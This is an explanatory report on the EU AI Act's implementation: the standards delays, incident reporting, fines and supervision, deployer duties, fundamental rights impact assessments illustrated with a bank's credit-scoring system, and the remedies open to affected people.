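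The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in May 2023, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Act was not final until more than a year later, so the committees began work while its text was still changing. They missed the first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. In October 2026 they published one standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, while the rest remained in development. The research service's account of 21 October does not mention a citation of that standard in the Official Journal, and the standard gives no presumption of compliance until the Commission cites it there. Once cited, it would help the exam company with the quality management duties in Article 17, but not with the requirements on bias or accuracy.

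The delay affects some providers more than others. The exam company can assess itself even without standards, but a maker of facial recognition software can do so only if standards or common specifications are available. Without standards, a product manufacturer loses the option of avoiding a notified body. The amending regulation adds to the backlog by requiring the Commission to request standards that cover both the AI Act and the product laws.

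Critics' more basic objection is that this system leaves value judgements about people's rights to technical committees. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after all precautions must be "judged to be acceptable". Suppose the software wrongly fails two in a hundred dyslexic pupils but only one in a hundred of the others. An engineer can measure that gap, but whether schools should tolerate it is a question of fairness. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and companies can afford years of committee work more easily than disability groups can.

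Defenders reply that the standards are voluntary and cannot override the Act. They also point out that the Commission writes the request for standards, can refuse to cite a poor one and can adopt common specifications instead. Their most persuasive argument is that without standards, each provider would settle the same questions alone, in a file the public cannot see. The argument that standards are voluntary is weaker for biometrics, where a provider that departs from them has to go to a notified body. Standards could specify how providers measure differences between groups and leave the legislature to decide how large those differences may be, but Articles 9 and 10 set no such limits, so a committee, a provider or eventually a court will have to set them.

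### After the sale

Article 72 requires the company to collect and review schools' experience with the system under a written monitoring plan. The company could usefully track successful appeals and marks that teachers often change. The Commission was originally required to set a binding template for the plan, but it must now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for Annex III systems.

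If the company has reason to think its software breaches the Act, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the software, and inform the schools concerned.

The provider must also report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. The term covers death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Exam software is most likely to cause the last of these, for instance if an update unlawfully discriminates against pupils from an ethnic minority by lowering their marks.

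According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which broadly means one that harms people in several member states. The company may submit an incomplete first report if it needs more time for the details.

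The company must then investigate, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. This restricts online software in particular, because a quick fix can overwrite the faulty version. Medical devices have their own reporting rules, so under the AI Act their makers report only breaches of fundamental rights. The European Commission's guidance on these duties was due by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft, on 26 September.

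### When a school becomes the provider

A school can become subject to all of these duties. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer, distributor or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A group of schools that sets up a general-purpose writing assistant to mark exams could become a provider in this last way.

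The assistant's original provider is then no longer the provider of that specific system, but it must help the schools comply. Since July 2026, the Act has specified that this help includes supplying enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclosing known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving targeted access for testing and validation.

It can avoid all of this by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. Many suppliers of general-purpose tools will presumably do so, since it takes only a sentence in their terms. The schools could still rely on Article 25(4), which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components, including AI models, to agree in writing on the necessary information and technical access. Article 25(4) has no equivalent opt-out, though it exempts free and open-source components other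 than general-purpose AI models.

### Smaller firms, fines and enforcement

The amended Article 11 lets the exam company use a simplified form for its technical documentation. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the Commission has yet to establish it. If the company has no partner or linked enterprises, it may also simplify parts of its quality management system. The 2026 amendments extended the simplified form and lower fines to "small mid-caps". Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) defines these as firms that have outgrown the small and medium-sized category but have fewer than 750 employees, and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. The relief covers only paperwork and penalties, so a small company's software must still be as safe and fair as a large one's.

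Article 99, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, sets a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a provider that breaches its duties under Article 16, which include meeting the technical requirements. For small, medium-sized and small mid-cap firms, the lower figure is the limit. An exam company with a turnover of €8 million would risk at most €240,000, and a corporation with €2 billion would risk up to €60 million. Giving authorities incorrect or misleading information carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. The 2026 amendments also allow fines for companies that withhold the help Article 25 requires.

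Who supervises the exam company depends on who made the underlying model. If the company builds on another firm's general-purpose model, the national market surveillance authority supervises it. If the model's developer, or a company in the same group, sells the marking software, the AI Office has exclusive authority under Article 75. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Its authority over systems built on a developer's own model does not cover AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, or certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise schools that only use the software, regardless of who made the model.

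The penalties differ as well. Article 99(4) does not list the duty to report serious incidents, so to penalise a failure to report, a national authority would have to rely on a penalty in national law or argue that the failure revealed a defective quality management system. The AI Office, by contrast, can fine a company for breaching any applicable provision of the Act. It can also inspect business premises and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

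A national authority that suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. The EU says it centralised supervision to keep it coherent, since the Commission already supervises the underlying models. How well this works will depend partly on staffing. The amended Act calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's ordinary budget procedure.

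## Who must assess the effects on fundamental rights, and how?

Even a provider that tests a credit-scoring system carefully may not know which customers a particular bank will score or who will check the results, so the Act gives deployers their own duties. Article 26 applies to every deployer of a high-risk system, and Article 27 also requires some of them to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). For Annex III systems, both articles apply from 2 December 2027.

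Suppose a regional bank buys a system that scores people who apply for personal loans.

### What every deployer owes

AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, a page on the Commission's help site for the Act, lists the general duties in full. The bank must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. A loan officer who may never overrule a score does not have that authority. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. If the bank enters salaries but leaves out freelance income, the system will underrate freelancers, however well the provider built it.

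The bank must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and alert the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law automatically meets the monitoring duty. Because this exception covers only monitoring, the bank probably must still suspend use and report when required.

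Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. Deployers of Annex III systems that make or help make decisions about people must tell those people that the system is in use. The bank must therefore inform loan applicants even if a loan officer makes the final decision. A public authority may not use a system if it finds that the provider has not entered the system in the EU database.

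### Police searches of recorded footage

Article 26(10) adds a rule for "post-remote" biometric identification, which means identifying people from a distance in recorded material, such as by running facial recognition over last week's CCTV footage. When police use such a system to search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they must request authorisation in advance, or without undue delay and within 48 hours. The authorisation must come from a court, or from an administrative authority whose decision is binding and open to judicial review. If it refuses, the police must stop the search at once and delete the personal data linked to it. The article sets the 48-hour limit for requesting authorisation, although the AI Act Service Desk's summary describes it as the limit for obtaining authorisation.

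Police need no authorisation for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. They could therefore try to identify a robber from a shop's camera footage without asking a judge, but would need authorisation to trace the named suspect through other recordings. The exception is wide because putting a name to an unknown face is one of the main uses of facial recognition.

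Other limits apply in either case. Police may search only if there is a link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of an offence or a specific missing person. They may not rely solely on a match to make a decision that has adverse legal effects on someone. They must record each use in the police file and report annually to the market surveillance and data protection authorities. Member states may pass stricter laws.

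### Who must carry out a FRIA

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) for any Annex III system outside critical infrastructure. It also requires a FRIA from every deployer that uses AI for credit scoring, or for risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. The Act's recitals link public services to fields such as education, healthcare, social services and housing.

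| Deployer and use | FRIA? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| City council ranks job applicants | Yes | Public body using an Annex III system |
| Private company decides on admission to publicly funded schools | Yes | Private provider of a public service |
| Bank scores loan applicants | Yes | Credit scoring |
| Insurer prices life insurance | Yes | Life insurance |
| Supermarket chain ranks job applicants | No | Private employer without a public service |
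| Municipal waterworks uses AI to control pressure safely | No | Critical infrastructure |
| Public hospital uses software to detect strokes | No | High-risk through Annex I only |

Under Article 27, the duty depends on the type of organisation, not the task. A private hospital company that uses AI to rank job applications from nurses therefore seems to have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), although recruitment is not itself a public service.

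Under the exemption for older systems, a bank that starts using a model in 2028 that its provider first sold in 2026 seems to owe no FRIA until the model's design changes significantly.

### The six elements, applied to the bank

The bank must complete its assessment before it first uses the system. Article 27(1) requires six elements:

1. **The process in which the bank will use the system.** People apply online and receive a score. The bank approves high scores automatically and sends the rest to a loan officer.
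2. **How long and how often.** The bank plans to score about 200 applications a day for three years.
3. **The people and groups likely to be affected.** These include applicants and the partners or guarantors who share their finances. The bank might identify recent immigrants, young adults and people on disability benefits as groups that need particular attention.
4. **The specific risks of harm to them.** The provider's instructions may report more errors for people with less than two years of credit history. The bank should conclude that it could refuse creditworthy immigrants more often than other applicants. Payment records can also reveal an illness or a religion.
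5. **Human oversight in practice.** The bank describes which officers review scores, how much time they have for each case and when they should depart from the score.
6. **What happens if the harm occurs.** The bank names the person who can suspend the system and explains how it will reconsider earlier refusals and where applicants can complain.

The fourth element depends heavily on information from the provider. If the provider's instructions contain no results for immigrants, the bank would have to run its own tests.

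After completing the assessment, the bank must notify the market surveillance authority of the results and submit the filled-out template. For a bank, that authority is normally the national financial supervisor. Article 27 sets no deadline for the notification and does not require the supervisor to approve anything. Deployers may be exempt from notifying if an authority has exceptionally allowed a system onto the market before its conformity assessment, for reasons such as public security.

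In similar cases, the bank may rely on its own earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. Reusing its own FRIA makes sense for a second branch with comparable customers. Relying on the provider's assessment is riskier, because the provider knows the software but not the bank's customers or staff. The bank must update its information if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed. Extending the system to mortgages or halving the number of loan officers would clearly count, but the wording leaves that judgement to the bank. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) recommends that organisations also track errors, discriminatory outcomes and complaints during use, and update the assessment after any material change in the model, provider or context.

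### How the FRIA differs from a data protection impact assessment

The bank will almost certainly also need a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires one for extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The DPIA and the FRIA both describe a system, the risks to people and the safeguards, but a DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, while a FRIA starts from the use of an AI system in a particular process and looks at specific groups.

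The FRIA is weaker than the DPIA in some respects, although it is newer and often presented as broader. In a DPIA, the bank must assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate. It must also seek the views of the people concerned where appropriate, and consult the data protection authority before processing begins if a high risk remains. Article 27 contains no such rules. However, a FRIA normally goes to an authority, while a DPIA usually stays in the organisation's files.

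Article 27(4) originally provided that the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) "shall complement" the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which left unclear whether deployers had to repeat the same content in both. The EU replaced this wording in 2026, and deployers may now refer in the FRIA to the relevant sections of the DPIA or copy them in. Article 27(5) already called for an automated questionnaire, and it now also requires the AI Office's template to offer both options where relevant.

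Cross-references to the DPIA save work, but Article 27 does not expressly require the bank to attach it. The supervisor could therefore receive a form that refers to a DPIA it does not have and would need to request.

*Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes a method that software could use to identify the right affected by each possible consequence of using a system and classify the impact, so that the deployer can find a suitable remedy. In the bank's case, the method would link a higher rate of wrongful refusals among people of one ethnic origin to the right to non-discrimination in Article 21 of the EU Charter.

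### The template is still a draft

The AI Office published a draft template on 16 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. The template follows the six elements, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) contributed to it. A draft explanatory notice covers who must carry out a FRIA, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's obligations. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. Deployers had until 4 December to volunteer to test the draft on one of their own systems.

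The European Commission expects deployers to use the final template and plans to turn it into an online tool. The consultation meets a request that the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions (ENNHRI) made in April 2025. ENNHRI (2025) argued that rights bodies could supply expertise early, making the process more cost-effective.

### What is known about whether such assessments work

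Nobody can yet measure how well fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27 protect people, because no deployer has had to carry one out. The available research mainly shows how organisations handle risks to fundamental rights when they are not required to carry out such an assessment.

The most relevant study is FRA's *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment of impact* reports that the study draws on 38 interviews with providers, users and experts in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The interviews covered asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. The researchers also used desk research and focus groups, according to van der Have's presentation *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025).

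FRA found that providers generally knew about risks to privacy, data protection and non-discrimination, but many did not consider the wider implications for fundamental rights. Many developers, sellers and users of AI in high-risk areas did not know how to assess or reduce such risks systematically. A sample of 38 cannot show how common these problems are across the EU, and the study did not cover banks or insurers. The fieldwork took place in 2024, around the time the Act was adopted, and van der Have notes that there was still uncertainty about the Act then. The findings are a good reason to give deployers a method for assessing these risks, but they do not show that deployers will learn to use it well by completing a mandatory form.

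Several methods already exist. In October 2026, the Catalan data protection authority released a free desktop tool that rates four risk indicators for each affected right (Rijo, 2026, *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights*). In May 2026, the legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a method note for EU-funded researchers. The note includes a section on participation and makes clear that it is not official EU guidance (Mantelero, 2026).

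The method for EU-funded researchers rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on four-level scales (Rijo, 2026, *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*). The method gives no numerical scores and does not average across rights. This is sensible because if the bank's system posed a severe risk of discrimination and almost no risk to freedom of expression, an average would make it look moderately safe.

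A tool can make an assessment easier to complete and compare. To find out whether it protects people, researchers would need to know how often deployers change or abandon an AI system after using the tool, and whether wrongful decisions then become rarer. The AI Office's test of its template could provide early evidence on the first question if the office records what participants change about their systems, as well as whether they find the form clear.

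### The main objections

*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, warns that a simplified process could encourage a "tick box culture". *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper, describes the fundamental rights impact assessment as a substantive process that depends on context and on legal and ethical expertise.

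Article 27 permits a poor fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) as well as a good one. Three of its six required elements call only for a description, and it sets no standard for depth or evidence. Mantelero (2025) calls for clearer criteria and a more coherent framework that combines the Act's different assessments. The penalties are also weak. The fines in Article 99(4) cover deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27, so the penalty for a bank that skips its FRIA depends mainly on national law. Template questions that require figures, such as error rates by group, would make empty answers easier to spot.

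A form can also miss people who belong to more than one disadvantaged group. Lasek-Markey and Hogan (2025), in *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, examine the FRIA with a focus on such overlaps and on vulnerability. If the bank checks error rates only for women and for immigrants separately, it might find both acceptable and miss a much higher rate for immigrant women.

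The AI Act does not require deployers to consult affected people. Under *Recital 96* (AI Act Service Desk), they "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. ENNHRI considers such engagement essential, and CECU argues that a meaningful FRIA must include it. A strict duty would be costly for a small municipality. A bank cannot interview everyone who might apply for a loan, but it could cheaply ask a debt-advice charity to review its assessment. The charity may know, for instance, that seasonal workers miss payments in winter and catch up in summer. ENNHRI and CECU's objection is persuasive, particularly since the GDPR already provides for seeking people's views in a DPIA, and a proportionate duty to consult would have been workable.

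Article 27 does not require a deployer to give up its plan, however high the risk. The bank could record a serious risk of discrimination, notify the supervisor and still start using the system.

Other rules reduce this gap. The duty to suspend in Article 26 also covers risks to fundamental rights, and a bank that has recorded such a risk can hardly deny knowing about it. Discrimination law also applies. Under Article 82, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a market surveillance authority can order corrective measures for a system that complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. These safeguards depend on the bank being honest or the supervisor reading the file. They also give the bank a reason to understate its risks, because a candid FRIA could become evidence against it.

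**Private employers.** A person who applies for a job at the city council benefits from a FRIA, but the same person applying to the supermarket chain does not, even if both employers use the same ranking tool. The chain still has its duties under Article 26 and will usually need a DPIA, and the provider must manage risks to fundamental rights. These duties cover much of the same ground, but they do not oblige the chain to send an authority an assessment of its own hiring process, and the provider cannot know how each employer will use the scores. Concern about the burden on small firms would better justify an exemption based on size than one for almost all private employers. FRA found a lack of systematic assessment in the areas it studied, including employment.

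### What an affected person can do

Suppose a loan officer at the bank sees a low score and refuses a loan to a nurse who moved to the country a year ago.

The nurse can ask the bank for an explanation. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision is based on the output of an Annex III system not used for critical infrastructure, has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. This right, like the other rules for high-risk systems, is probably not in effect yet.

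Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and EU or national law can restrict it. A contribution published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR has an equivalent right. But the GDPR right mainly covers fully automated decisions, so Article 86 is most useful in cases like the nurse's, where a person decides with the help of a score.

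BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues, on behalf of European consumer organisations, that consumers must be able to use the explanation to challenge the decision. By that standard, the bank would need to say more than "your score was too low". It could usefully explain that a short credit history lowered the score most and that the officer made no further checks. The nurse could then respond with foreign payment records. Article 86 sets no deadline for the bank's answer and gives no right to see the bank's FRIA.

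The nurse can also complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* explains that any person or organisation can do so if they have grounds to consider that someone has infringed the Act. A consumer group could therefore complain about the bank without having applied for a loan. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not entitle the nurse to a new credit decision or compensation. For those, the nurse would have to rely on other law and possibly go to court.

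A third option is an equality body or another public authority that protects fundamental rights. Under the original Article 77, such a body could demand documents about Annex III systems directly from the bank or the provider. Since the European Union amended the article in 2026, the body must send its request to the market surveillance authority, which obtains the documents from the company if necessary. The market surveillance authority must act without undue delay, but the article sets no fixed deadline.

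This gives rights bodies a single contact, and the authority may already have the bank's FRIA. The amended article also covers any information or documentation created or maintained under the Act, whereas it previously covered only documents about Annex III systems. But an equality body now depends on another authority's speed and staffing. Recital 36 confirms that such bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly, so the effect of the change will vary between countries.

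If the documents do not show whether the bank broke the law, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system. The test could compare the scores for pairs of applications that differ only in the length of the applicant's credit history in the country. The body must treat the information it obtains as confidential under Article 78, so the nurse may learn the outcome without seeing all the evidence.
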